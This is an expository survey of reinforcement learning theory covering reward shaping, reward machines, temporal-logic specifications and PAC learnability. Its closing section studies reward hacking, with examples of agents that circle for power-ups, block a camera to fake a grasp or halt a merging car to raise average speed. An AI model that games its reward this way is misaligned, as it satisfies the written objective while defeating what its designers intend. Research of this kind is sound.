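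*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because both agents must see the same sequence of samples. That condition is less strict than it sounds when the agents store their values in a table. They begin with the same action probabilities, so any given history is as likely for one as for the other. The equivalence is harder to use with a neural network, since a designer can't set the network's initial values state by state.

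The step penalty on the 60-state chain is shaping with a constant potential. It results from multiplying the goal reward by 20 and giving every state before the end of the episode a potential of 20. With γ = 0.95, an ordinary state then gives a reward of 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1, and the goal gives 20 − 20 = 0. This potential contains no information about where the goal is, so it helps only through optimistic starting values. Wiewiora warns that a potential that makes the starting values too low can slow learning instead.

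The most informative potential is the optimal value function V\*, which gives the best expected return from each state. With this potential, the expected shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for every worse action, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. The shaped reward is therefore ideal by Sowerby and colleagues' second measure, the subjective discount, even though its action gaps are no larger than those of the unshaped reward.

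A designer who knew V\* would already have solved the task, but an estimate can help. In a grid where moves succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise go in a random direction, Ng and colleagues estimated V\* as minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. Using estimates like this as potentials made training much more efficient in their grid worlds.

### How offset and scale slow learning

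Even a perfect potential can fail with the wrong starting values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used V\* as the potential for a Q-learning agent on a 25 by 25 grid:

| Initial value of every action | Result within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| −1 | No convergence |
| 1 | No convergence |
| 0 | Fast convergence, but slow to stabilise |
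| Slightly pessimistic | Fast and stable convergence |

They print the last initial value as 0.01 but describe it as pessimistic, so they probably meant −0.01.

The reason lies in the first update. When all the values still equal Q_init, trying an action raises its value if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ) Q_init and lowers it if the reward is below. With γ = 0.95 and initial values of −1, this threshold is −0.05. In the starting corner, the best move has a shaped reward of 0 and bumping into a wall has one of about −0.0045, so both are above the threshold. Whichever action the agent tries first then looks better than the untried ones, so an agent that first bumps into the wall may keep doing so.

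Initial values of 1 put the threshold at 0.05, and then even the best move turns out worse than the agent's estimate. The agent therefore tries every move, but with a learning rate of 0.1, the first update lowers a value of 1 by only 0.005. The agent needs many visits before its values reflect the hint.

Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. The constant shifts every ordinary reward by b, and they choose

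b = (1 − γ) Q_init − (the original reward for an ordinary step)

They tested initial values of −1, 0 and 1 in a grid where only the goal gave a reward, using a potential based on distance to the goal. Agents reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the initial values.

The same correction was less reliable when the original reward was −1 per step. Matching that reward requires a b close to 1, which lowers the potential of ordinary states by about 20. Since the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, the agent can receive a large reward for ending an episode anywhere, including at the time limit. Some runs learned the task very quickly, while others kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. As guaranteed, the optimal policy was the same in every run, but some runs never found it.

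Rescaling the potential does not fix the offset. A potential that rises evenly also has a problem with small steps. Suppose it rises from 0 to 1 over the 48 moves from one corner of the grid to the other, so each correct move adds about 0.021. With γ = 0.95, the shaping reward for a correct move is

0.95 × (Φ + 0.021) − Φ ≈ 0.020 − 0.05Φ

The shaping reward turns negative once Φ passes about 0.4, so for the last 60% of the route the agent receives a small penalty for moving in the right direction. To avoid this, Müller and Kudenko used potentials that grow exponentially.

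They also tested the shift with neural networks. In Mountain Car, the agent must rock a car back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 reward on every step. Agents solved it reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and a shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty, worked best. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright. Shifts of zero or below helped and positive ones ruined training, but the exact value otherwise mattered little. A network's initial values can't be matched precisely, because training on some states also changes the values of states the agent has never visited.

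### When a hint provably saves exploration

An agent that plans with a learned model uses hints differently. One such algorithm, R-max, assigns a very high value to any state it has not explored enough, then plans a route there. Grześ shows that only the potentials of these under-explored states can affect where R-max goes next, by making some of them look more promising than others.

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, used a planner of this kind to calculate how much exploration a hint can save. The hint is an estimate Ṽ of the optimal value function, and its quality depends on a factor β of at least 1:

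Ṽ(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

If β is 1.5, the estimate can be as low as two thirds of the true value but never above it. The method's safety depends on the right-hand inequality, which makes βṼ an upper limit on a state's value. The left-hand inequality keeps that limit from being too high to be useful.

Gupta and colleagues started from UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action and estimates where the action leads. It then plans as if rarely tried actions earned a bonus. They made two changes:

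- The standard bonus is proportional to the episode length H, because an unknown state could be worth up to H. The new bonus is roughly proportional to βṼ and can be much smaller.
- While planning, the algorithm lowers any estimated value of a state that exceeds βṼ(s).

The second change lets the agent rule out parts of the environment. Suppose the best route from the current state is worth 10, and a wrong turn gives no reward itself and leads to a region worth 6. With β = 1.5, the upper limit for that region is at most 9, so the agent stops taking the turn once it has tried it often enough to know where it leads, without having to explore the region beyond. With β = 1.9, the limit could be as high as 11.4, and the agent might have to search the whole region to learn that it is worse.

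The result is a bound on regret, the total return that the agent loses over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors in the first term, the bound has the form

H × β × Ṽmax × √(S_left × A × T) + a term that grows with log T

Here Ṽmax is the largest value of the hint, A is the number of actions, and S_left is the number of states that the hint does not rule out. In the long run the first term dominates. The number of episodes T needed to reach a given average loss per episode is then proportional to S_left, so a hint that rules out half the states can halve T. The second term accounts for the loss from trying wrong turns until the agent can reject them, and it is larger when the hint only narrowly rules them out.

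Simulations in small mazes fit this account. Gupta and colleagues made hints by multiplying the true values by random factors. The agent learned fastest with both limited values and smaller bonuses, and limiting the values usually helped more than shrinking the bonuses. The gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and the goal lay to the left, because the agent could use the hint to rule out the right-hand side. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Hints with β of 1.2 and 1.5 worked about equally well, but very large values of β made performance worse.

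This is the clearest proof that a rough hint can reduce exploration, but it covers a narrower case than most reward shaping. The hint affects the bonus and the upper limit, and the agent never receives it as a reward. The proof therefore does not apply to a Q-learning or PPO agent that is given extra reward for keys and doors. The designer also needs a rough value for every state, though the algorithm can choose β from a list during training.

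### Shaping without the guarantee

Two sources disagree about how much practitioners rely on the theorem, and neither gives a count. According to Parr's slides, "everybody changed how they do shaping" after the 1999 paper. Gupta and colleagues write that unbiased potential-based shaping is rarely used in practice, and that most applications use carefully designed rewards that may be biased.

There are good reasons to accept some bias. A bonus for opening a door is easier to specify than a useful potential, because it requires only a way to detect that event rather than a sensible value for every state. The guarantee also concerns the optimal policy, which a learner on a hard task may never reach. A designer may prefer a reward whose optimal policy is slightly wrong if it helps the agent learn most of the task.

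The potential-based form also preserves any faults in the original reward. If that reward leaves out something the designer cares about, such as smooth movement, no potential can add it. However, a bad potential can only waste training time, as Parr points out. It can't make riding in circles the best policy, as a bad bonus can.

Recent work tries to avoid designing a potential by letting it change during training. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but Müller and Kudenko note that policy invariance also holds for potentials that change over time, although shaping is then no longer equivalent to choosing initial values.

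*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. The method requires no knowledge of the task and a one-line code change to existing algorithms. For agents that store their value estimates in a table, Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the method converges and preserves the optimal policy if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

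With γ = 0.99, that upper limit is about 0.005. In tests on 40 Atari games, the best overall setting was around 2, about 400 times larger, so the proof does not explain the faster learning in those tests. The game-by-game comparison also gives the method an advantage, because it uses the best of six non-zero settings for each game, with five runs per setting.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards or other guidance during training. It finds that theory is well established on when a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one, but limited on when shaping makes a task easier. The existing guarantees apply directly only to methods that add a term to the original reward, and do not automatically cover methods that replace it, such as those that retrain a reward model on human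 preferences. A potential that depends on the state of a reward machine changes as the task progresses, but the 1999 theorem still applies because the potential is a fixed function of the environment's state and the machine's state together.

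## Does a specification in formal logic guarantee that an agent can learn?

A logical specification defines exactly what counts as success, but it does not guarantee that an agent can learn to succeed. For many formulas, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy in every environment after a fixed amount of training. Agents also fail on formulas for which such a guarantee is possible.

### Running a reward machine

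Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine by five parts:

- a finite set of machine states;
- the state in which the machine starts;
- a set of terminal states, which end the task;
- a transition rule, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred;
- a reward rule, which in the simplest version gives a number for each transition.

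The machine takes as input the events on each step, such as "the agent has reached the coffee", rather than the agent's raw observations. Someone has to write a separate labelling function to identify these events.

Their example is an office grid in which the agent must fetch coffee and take it to the office without stepping on a decoration.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
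|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Either | Anything else | Unchanged | 0 |

Suppose the agent passes through the office, finds the coffee and then returns to the office. Its first visit to the office earns no reward and leaves the machine in its first state. Reaching the coffee moves the machine to its second state, and returning to the office earns a reward of 1.

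To make this reward Markov again, the learner treats each pair of environment state s and machine state u as a single state. These pairs form the *product* of the environment and the machine. The environment determines the next s, and the machine's transition rule determines the next u. Q-learning keeps an entry Q(s, u, a) for each pair and action a.

A finite machine has finite memory, so it can record whether the agent has coffee or count to three, but it can't keep an unlimited count.

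### Sharing experience across machine states

The product alone gives the agent memory but doesn't otherwise help it learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues help the agent learn by giving it access to the machine. After each real step, the agent computes the reward and next machine state that would have followed from each machine state, and updates its table for all of them.

Suppose the agent reaches the office without coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. With shared experience, the agent also records that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 if it had been carrying coffee. By the time it finds the coffee, it may already know the way to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy with these extra updates.

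They also tested a hierarchical method, which learns a separate short policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learned faster at first but ended up with worse behaviour, because each short policy learns to reach its own subgoal as quickly as possible. In the office, the agent goes to the nearest coffee even when a more distant one lies on a shorter overall route.

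Two tasks with a simulated running robot show when each method helps. In the first, the robot earned 1,000 points for each lap between two markers. It completed about 9 laps per episode with shared experience and about 6 with the hierarchical method. The same learning algorithm without either method was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

In the second task, the robot had to pass a series of markers and received a reward only at the last one. Shared experience helped a little but was unreliable, because no step earns a reward from any machine state until the robot physically reaches the last marker. Sharing helps the agent learn more from each success, but it doesn't help the agent reach the first one. The hierarchical method, which gave its short policies a bonus at every marker, did best.

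### Shaping over machine states

A machine can also supply a potential for reward shaping. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that calculates the value of each machine state as if the machine were a small environment where the agent could make any event happen at will. For the coffee errand with γ = 0.9, the value is 1 with the coffee and 0.9 without it.

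Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negatives of these values as potentials, −1 and −0.9, with 0 at the end of the task. The shaped rewards are:

- an ordinary step without coffee: 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09
- picking up the coffee: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0
- an ordinary step with coffee: 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1
- delivering the coffee: 1 + 1 = 2
- stepping on a decoration: 0.9 without coffee, 1 with it

They describe the rise from 0.09 to 0.1 as an incentive to collect the coffee, but discounting cancels it. An agent that never collects the coffee gets 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 in total. An agent that collects it at once and then stands still gets 0 on that step and 0.1 on every later one, which also totals 0.9. An agent that immediately breaks a decoration gets the same total. All three policies earned nothing under the original reward, and potential-based shaping keeps them tied.

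The benefit probably comes from the starting values. In the grid experiments, every entry in the table started at 2, although the errand can earn at most 1. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the shaping has the same effect as starting the entries at 1.1 when the agent doesn't have the coffee and at 1 when it does. These values are still optimistic, but the agent needs less experience to correct them.

This explanation would also fit the mixed results. Shaping helped Q-learning in the grid worlds, with and without shared experience, but it did not help in the continuous tasks, where the agents used neural networks. A network's estimates usually start near zero, and lowering them by 0.9 or 1 would make the agent pessimistic. Toro Icarte and colleagues do not test this explanation.

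The calculation also doesn't account for how hard each event is to bring about. Zhou and Li criticized the 2019 method for the same reason. Because the shaping is potential-based, this error can slow learning but can't make a detour optimal.

### Three formulas in temporal logic

Designers can write a formula instead of drawing a machine. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, combines statements about the current state with operators for time, such as G for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "on the next step". A formula is true or false of an entire infinite trajectory, and the agent's objective is to maximise the probability that it is true. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give formulas for three standard control tasks:

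| Task | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | G up | The pole always stays up |
| Mountain Car | F goal | The car eventually reaches the goal |
| Pendulum | F G up | The pendulum eventually swings up and stays up forever |

A finite recording can't always show whether one of these formulas is true. If the pole falls, G up is false, but a pole that has stayed up for a million steps may still fall. If the car reaches the goal, F goal is true, but a car that hasn't reached it yet may still do so. For the pendulum, no finite recording can show that the formula is true or that it is false.

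Yang and colleagues asked when an algorithm can give a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it uses may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee must hold in every environment.

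They proved that such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is *finitary*, which means that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "The pole is up now and on the next step" is finitary, but none of the three formulas in the table is.

### Two environments that a learner cannot tell apart

The proof uses two environments, each with three states: a waiting room, a goal and a dead end. The agent starts in the waiting room and has two actions.

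| Action in the waiting room | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | Reaches the goal with probability p | Enters the dead end with probability p |
| a2 | Enters the dead end with probability p | Reaches the goal with probability p |

Each time the agent takes the right action in the waiting room, it reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise stays where it is. Under the formula "eventually reach the goal", always taking the right action succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, as long as it is above 0, because the agent can keep trying forever, while always taking the wrong action succeeds with probability 0.

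Until the agent leaves the waiting room, its experience is the same in both environments, so it can only guess which action is right. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is (1 − p)^N. Any way of guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments. To keep the failure probability down to δ in both, the learner therefore needs

½ (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

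For δ = 0.1 and p = 0.001, this is about 1,600 samples. For p of one in a million, it is 1.6 million. The designer doesn't know p, and any number of samples is too few if p is small enough. Better exploration would not help, because the result also covers learners that can sample any action in any state at any time.

A discounted reward avoids the problem because the agent's choice of action hardly changes the value it gets. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ = 0.99 and p of one in a million, the right action is worth only about 0.0001. The wrong action is worth 0, so a learner that picks it still gets within 0.001 of the best policy's value. Under the formula, the difference in value between the two actions is as large as possible.

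"Never enter the dead end" fails in the same two environments. Yang and colleagues show that every formula that isn't finitary has an infinite trajectory whose verdict could still be reversed at any point, and they build a similar pair of environments around it. They also ran several published algorithms for LTL and found that the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

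The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but an agent may still learn well in a particular one. If a designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, the lower bound for this pair falls to about 160 samples. Yang and colleagues point to a 2014 algorithm that gives a guarantee when the designer supplies a minimum transition probability.

The positive half of the theorem guarantees that some algorithm can learn "reach the goal within 250 steps", because that specification is finitary. But the proof uses an algorithm for environments with finitely many states, and this algorithm needs more samples as the number of states grows. The proof gives no guarantee for PPO on a large DoorKey grid.

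### Translating a formula into rewards

Most methods for learning from LTL translate the formula into rewards and then run a standard algorithm. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies what such translations can preserve. The designer knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities. A correct translation must therefore ensure that, whatever those probabilities are, any policy that maximises the reward also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula.

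They prove that no discounted reward can do this for "eventually reach the goal", even if the reward depends on the whole history. In their counterexample, the agent chooses between a quick, risky route and a slow, certain one. For example, the quick route might reach the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise lead to a dead end, while the slow route leads to a room where the agent has a 0.002 probability of reaching the goal on each step. The slow route is better under the formula because the agent is certain to reach the goal if it waits long enough.

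However, with a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the quick route is worth 0.9 and the slow one about 0.17. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the slow route's value to 0.95, and the agent correctly chooses it. But if the chance of leaving the room is 0.0002 instead of 0.002, the slow route is worth only 0.67, and the agent wrongly chooses the quick one again. Alur and colleagues describe published translations that are correct once γ, or a similar setting, is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on probabilities the designer doesn't know.

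Averaging rewards over an infinite run, instead of discounting them, solves this particular problem. The machine gives a reward of 1 on every step after the agent has reached the goal, so the expected long-run average equals the probability of reaching it. A similar machine works for formulas that forbid something forever.

The approach fails for "visit the charger infinitely often". An agent that visits once every thousand steps satisfies this formula, but its average reward may be lower than that of an agent that charges constantly and has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end. Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine defined only on events avoids this problem in every environment.

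Average rewards are also sensitive to tiny errors. Suppose an agent must choose one of two rooms and stay safe there forever. The first room has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident on each step, and the second has none. An agent that stays in the first room will eventually have an accident with probability 1, but its chance of having one in the first 1,000 steps is only about 0.1%. A learner that estimates the probabilities from experience could easily pick the first room and rate that policy as the best. Alur and colleagues use environments of this kind to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas, a narrower version of Yang and colleagues' theorem.

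### What time limits and discounting give up

A time limit restores the guarantee by making the formula finitary, but it also changes the task. If the agent has 500 steps, the slow route, with an exit probability of 0.002 per step, succeeds only about 63% of the time, so the risky route becomes the right choice.

Discounting the logic itself has a similar effect. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives a PAC algorithm for formulas whose temporal operators count later steps for less. The algorithm plans for only the first T steps, where

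T ≥ log ε / log λ

and λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is 459. Anything that happens afterwards can change the value of a trajectory by at most 0.01, which also means that an accident on step 500 hardly counts. An exactly optimal policy may need infinite memory, although a nearly optimal one needs only a finite amount.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a more general condition. An objective is PAC-learnable if a procedure can compute closer and closer approximations of its value. They use this condition to prove that three objectives from earlier work are learnable.

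These are good trades for most practical tasks, since few designers would want a robot that is certain to succeed but might take arbitrarily long. The loss matters more for safety, where "no accident in the next 459 steps" may be much weaker than what the designer meant. A designer who doesn't want to change the formula can use an algorithm that returns the best policy it has found, along with a bound on that policy's error. But the bound can be as large as 1, which any policy would meet.

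### Refining a specification that is too coarse

A finite horizon makes a guarantee possible, but ordinary learners still fail on many finite tasks. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) call a specification *coarse* if its logical structure or the regions it names are too crude for an algorithm to turn it into rewards that an agent can learn from effectively. A coarse specification can still be logically correct. Their system, AutoSpec, tries to repair coarse specifications without the user's help.

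AutoSpec works with SpectRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019) proposed in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. A SpectRL specification can require the agent to reach a region, stay within safe states, complete tasks in sequence, or complete one of several alternatives. A graph can represent the specification, with regions as nodes and tasks as edges. Each edge is the task of getting from one region to another while staying safe, and a learning algorithm trains a separate policy for it.

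When a trained policy succeeds too rarely on an edge, AutoSpec collects trajectories from it and tries four repairs in order:

1. *SeqRefine* shrinks the target region to the part that the agent has actually reached, and removes from the safe region the places where trajectories ended in failure.
2. *AddRefine* adds a waypoint, using the midpoints of successful trajectories.
3. *PastRefine* separates the starting points that led to success from those that led to failure, and keeps the successful side.
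4. *OrRefine* adds a route through another region that already leads to the target.

AutoSpec trains a policy on each repaired edge and keeps the first repair that brings the success rate above a threshold. It then retrains the policies affected by the change.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the repairs are *sound*, meaning every trajectory that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. Shrinking the target or safe regions only makes the task stricter. Adding a detour or waypoint is also sound because the agent must still stay within the original safe region and finish at the original target.

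A sound refinement of a specification may still be unlearnable. A specification that no trajectory can satisfy would be a sound refinement of any other specification, much as the all-zero reward satisfies every DoorKey constraint. AutoSpec therefore has to train an agent to find out whether a repair helps.

AutoSpec is also not *complete*, since it may find no repair even when a good one exists. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no method can be both sound and complete in general. In environments with continuous states that can encode arbitrary computer programs, no algorithm can always determine even whether a given policy reaches a region with a required probability.

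They tested the repairs in a world of nine rooms, with one environment designed for each kind of fault.

| Fault in the specification | Repair | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region lies in a blocked room | Shrink the target | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a narrow passage where the agent often fails | Shrink the safe region | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy to learn reliably | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
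| The goal is unreachable from part of an earlier region | Restrict the starting points | 40% | 80% |

In a fifth test, the direct route was blocked and the agent never succeeded by taking it, but OrRefine found a way through another region. These gains are large, but each environment contained the fault that its repair was designed to fix. The tests show that the repairs work as intended, but they don't measure how often real specifications have these faults.

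A harder test used 100 rooms in a 10 by 10 grid. The researchers placed the regions at random and gave each pair of neighbouring rooms a door with probability 0.5. AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60% according to the main text, or about 50% according to the appendix. The most common obstacle was a single edge on which the original policy succeeded only 10–15% of the time. Waypoints and smaller targets raised that to 50–70%. In some layouts the edge remained almost impassable, and AutoSpec switched to another branch of the specification.

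The results come from five random layouts, and AutoSpec used more computation time, about 390 seconds compared with 240. The success rates were calculated by multiplying the rates for separate edges, so real runs could succeed less often if one policy tends to leave the agent in a part of a region where the next policy performs poorly.

In a 100-room task with a fixed layout, AutoSpec's success depended on the learning algorithm. With DIRL, which concentrates on one edge before moving to the next, the repairs raised success from nearly zero to about 60%. With LSTS, which spreads its training across all the edges, the agent never succeeded on the edges to the last two intermediate regions and the goal. AutoSpec needs successful trajectories to calculate a smaller target or a waypoint, so it could not repair the specification. It can make rare successes more common, but it cannot help an agent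 that never succeeds, which is the same problem that a sparse reward has when the agent never finds it.

### Machines that read observations directly

AutoSpec can adjust the regions in a specification, but someone has to define them first. Reward machines similarly need a labelling function. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes that function by putting conditions on the observations directly into the machine. For example, a transition might require the agent's horizontal position to be at least 5 and less than 6, instead of requiring a label such as "in the left office".

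Zhou and Li used the name *symbolic reward machine* in 2022 for a different kind of machine. Theirs leaves some reward values unspecified, and its conditions and rewards can depend on the whole trajectory. Krug and Neider's conditions depend only on the latest observation, so the machine's state has to store any information about earlier ones. Krug and Neider object that Zhou and Li's rewards are so expressive that, in theory, the automaton is unnecessary.

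Their first algorithm, QSRM, needs a complete machine from the user and shares experience across machine states in the same way as Toro Icarte and colleagues' method. QSRM is more convenient than the older method with labels but performed exactly the same in their tests, which they expected because the two make the same updates.

The second algorithm, LSRM, learns the machine during training:

1. It starts with a machine that has one state.
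2. While the agent trains, it compares the machine's rewards with those from the environment.
3. If they differ, it saves the trajectory as a counterexample.
4. It uses a constraint solver to find a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces the rewards in all the saved trajectories.
5. It restarts training with the new machine.

The user either lists the possible conditions or supplies a template, such as "each coordinate lies between two numbers", and lets the solver find the numbers. LSRM therefore needs no hand-written labels, but the user must still know roughly what the conditions look like. In the version with templates, Krug and Neider also set the number of conditions per state in advance.

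They tested the algorithms on errands in an office grid, such as visiting two offices in order and returning to the start, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for the three stages. Ordinary Q-learning did badly because it had no memory of the earlier stages. LSRM performed optimally in the grid version, and well but not optimally in continuous versions and a modified Mountain Car task. The neural-network version of QSRM also fell short of optimal in those tasks despite receiving the correct machine, so errors in the learned machine aren't the only cause of the shortfall. Those errors could be very small, as when the solver placed the edge of a room at 4.99995 instead of 5 in one continuous office task.

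LSRM recovers a reward rule that the environment already applies, so someone must still have chosen the rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Krug and Neider prove that LSRM converges to an equivalent machine if the agent observes every possible sequence of states infinitely often. In practice, LSRM can learn about a stage of the task only after the agent has reached that stage and received a reward. The office errands give a reward at every stage, which makes learning much easier than if only the last stage did.

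## When does an agent satisfy the written reward and miss the intent?

An agent satisfies the written reward and misses the intent when an unintended behaviour earns at least as much written reward as the intended one and the agent can find it. Researchers call this *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*. Two examples are the DoorKey agent that keeps picking up and dropping the key and the agent that rode a bicycle in circles.

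*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard examples. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded with the game's own score spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In the other example, a model trained on human judgements rewarded a robot for grasping an object. The robot placed itself between the object and the camera instead, and the model wrongly gave it a high reward. The problem therefore affects both written and learned rewards.

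### Comparing the returns

An agent can also miss the intent because it has learned badly, and this can look the same as a fault in the written reward. To tell the two apart, the designer can compare the learned behaviour's return under the written reward with the return for an example of the intended behaviour, taken from a demonstration or a hand-coded policy.

| Return of the learned behaviour | Diagnosis |
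|---|---|
| Higher than the intended behaviour's | The reward is wrong |
| Lower than the intended behaviour's | Learning got stuck |
| About the same | The reward doesn't separate the two, and the agent will probably learn whichever is easier to find |

In DoorKey, if the penalty for dropping the key is only 0.1, the agent can earn more by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it than by completing the task. The reward is therefore wrong, and more training would only make the agent better at repeating this cycle. With the original penalty of 0.2, an agent that picks up the key and then stands still earns 0.2. It would earn more by completing the task, so it needs more exploration or training, or a reward that is easier to learn from.

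The returns for the learned behaviour and the demonstration must use the same discount factor and time limit. If the demonstration is clumsy, a skilled agent may earn a higher return simply by doing the task better, so the designer should check the task score before concluding that the reward is at fault. A low return for the learned behaviour shows only that this particular behaviour doesn't beat the intended one under the written reward. Some other behaviour that the agent hasn't found may still do so.

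### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues turned the comparison into a general definition. They call the written reward a *proxy* and contrast it with the *true reward*, which captures what the designer wants. Write J for a policy's expected return. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are an unhackable pair if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. The definition covers all pairs of policies, not just the optimal ones, because training rarely ends at an optimum and may pass through many policies on the way.

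Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It either cleans a room or doesn't, and each room it cleans has a value.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen alone |

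The proxy can safely leave things out here only if, together, they matter no more than the least important thing it includes. This is hard to check when the designer doesn't know the true values exactly.

Even the safe rows are no longer safe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, a policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing is worth 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

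Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite environment, an agent that may use any stochastic policy can hack a proxy reward, raising the proxy's value while lowering the true reward's. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value weights each reward by the policy's discounted visits to it. Small changes in the action probabilities can shift those visits in every direction the environment allows, and each reward function has one direction in which its value rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small shift raises one value and lowers the other.

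The all-zero DoorKey reward passes this test because it gives every policy the same value. Potential-based shaping also passes because it lowers every policy's value by the same amount, but an ordinary bonus for opening doors almost never passes.

### What restricting the policies changes

Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to consider only good policies, the ones a competent learner would end up with. The set of all policies within some margin of the best proxy return still contains every small variation on some policy, and their proof requires only that property. The same is true of the set of nearly deterministic policies.

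For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful proxy is always unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. Their proof gradually changes the true reward until one comparison is about to reverse. At that point two policies tie, and a tie doesn't count as a disagreement. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of only two policies always lie on one line, and a proxy that ranks one policy above the other must either agree with the true reward or reverse its ranking.

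The result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, because that set is finite. But PPO trains stochastic policies, and finding the safe proxy requires the true reward, which the designer couldn't write down. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, a trusted reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the repaired reward. It proves that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable on those two, so the optimal policy can't beat the reference under the repaired reward while doing worse under the true one.

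Forbidding an action also shrinks the set of policies, but that alone doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the agent can still vary the probabilities of the remaining actions. It works if the forbidden action was the only source of conflict between the two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict, perhaps too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if no learner would ever find the only misranked policy, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. A hackable reward may therefore never be hacked, depending on the learner.

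### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how an agent's size affects its behavior under a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained agents of different sizes on each. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

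One of the sudden drops came from a highway where cars merge from a side road. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, while larger ones stopped the merging car altogether. Suppose 21 cars would all travel at 25 metres per second if the last one merged, and the other 20 would travel at 30 if it didn't. Stopping that car raises the average speed from 25 to 28.6, but it never finishes its journey. Stopping the car had always scored higher on the proxy, and the small networks behaved well only because they hadn't found that strategy.

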